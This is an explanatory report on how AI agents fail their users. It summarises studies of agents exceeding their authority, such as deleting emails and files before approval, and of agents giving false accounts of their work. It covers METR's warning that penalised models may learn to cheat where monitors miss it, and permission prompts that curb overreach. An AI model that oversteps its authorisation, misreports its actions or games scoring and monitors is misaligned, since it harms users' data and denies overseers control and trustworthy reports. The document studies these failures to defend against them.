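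When a model understands a request but knowingly disregards it, developers need to change its training and use checks that don't depend on its honesty. METR warns against simply penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring software and fixing them, so that cheating no longer earns a reward.

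### What users report, and what tests measure

Nobody has counted how often each of these breaks occurs, partly because a user sees only the result. The broadest collection of complaints comes from Mittal and colleagues, who gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They developed 23 categories of failure and had GPT-5.1 apply them to every post. In a check against human judgements, about 95% of its labels were right, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures. It identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts:

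| What went wrong | Share of reported failures | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted time or money, or stopped too early | 29.0% | Ran on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Didn't follow instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Gave a false account of its work or tools | 17.3% | Reported actions it hadn't taken (10.3%) |
| Misjudged its authority | 15.7% | Did work outside the task (7.5%) |
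| Flattered the user or was overconfident | 6.8% | Sounded more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | – |
| Passed a check but missed the point | 1.9% | – |

The largest group has little to do with misunderstanding the user. An agent that repeats the same failed step for an hour may have interpreted the request correctly. The 13.0% who complained of an ignored instruction could have encountered any of the last three breaks, because users can't tell whether the software lost the instruction or the model failed to follow it.

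The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how common each failure is in use. When Mittal and colleagues asked survey respondents which of the failures they had experienced, the ranking had almost no relation to the one from Reddit. Complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of the total over the 18 months. The researchers suggest that models may have become better at following instructions while people gave them longer jobs, which leave more room for waste.

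*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measures one kind of failure, actions the user hadn't authorised. In one example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could delete. The agent gives her a sensible list but has already deleted some. She loses nothing important, so a test that looked only for damage would miss the failure.

One study collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and expanded them into 286 tasks. Four models attempted every task in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in all. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setting to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

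Zhang and colleagues conclude that somebody who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is too strong, because they built the tasks from known failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. *SNARE* (2026) arrived at almost the same figure for coding agents, 19.51%, but it too used scenarios designed to draw out this behaviour. The figures are more useful for comparing conditions:

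- More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% with low effort, 19.1% with high).
- Agents overstepped about as often when the extra action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%).
- Ordinary pressures led them astray more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in their way (17.6%).

More reasoning didn't make agents overstep less, which suggests that too little thought about the request wasn't the main cause. But the extra reasoning may have been about how to finish the task and may not have covered what the user would allow. The tendency to overstep also seems to differ from the tendency to cheat. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the extreme cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but in this study all four models, including that one, overstepped at average rates between 15.4% and 23.7%.

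### Asking for permission

In Zhang and colleagues' study, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, the harness and the type of task, but it may still partly reflect which tasks led agents to ask questions. The study also used an ideal simulated user, which refused every action outside the task that an agent proposed.

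Software that makes an agent stop and ask seems to have a larger effect. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Three products that were more permissive overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, which would be hard to explain by how well the model understood the requests.

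Real users are less strict than the simulated one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of errands and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model decided which actions needed approval. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

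The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. The difference between the rule-writing and automatic-reviewer groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment was also not fully random, because Yan put all the later recruits in the group that wrote rules.

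The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. Users then usually agreed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, users had approved 133 when asked. The "never" rules worked every time they applied, but users chose only 16 of them.

Some of these approvals may not be failures, because an action can go beyond a request and still suit the person who made it. All 31 people whose rules led the agent to ask about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and they may have been glad of the suggestion. Reading private messages, which 17 of 23 approved, is harder to defend in this way, although the simulation involved no real messages.

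A rule might still have worked for Yue, despite Yan's results. Yue had already decided that the agent should delete nothing without her approval, and she tried to stop it as soon as she saw what it was doing, but she had no software to enforce her decision. A request for approval would probably also have saved ".env.old", but only if it had told the user that the file held the last copy of her login details. If the request had given only the file's name, the user could easily have made the same mistake as the agents.

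Current products make this kind of control difficult. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they can't inspect or control very well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and show clearly which actions the user can undo. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

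Asking the user only before irreversible steps would reduce the number of confirmation prompts, but the system has to identify those steps. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study were not reliably more careful when an action would do harm, so leaving this to the harness is safer than leaving it to the model. The harness can also make some steps reversible, for example by keeping deleted files in a recovery folder for a month.
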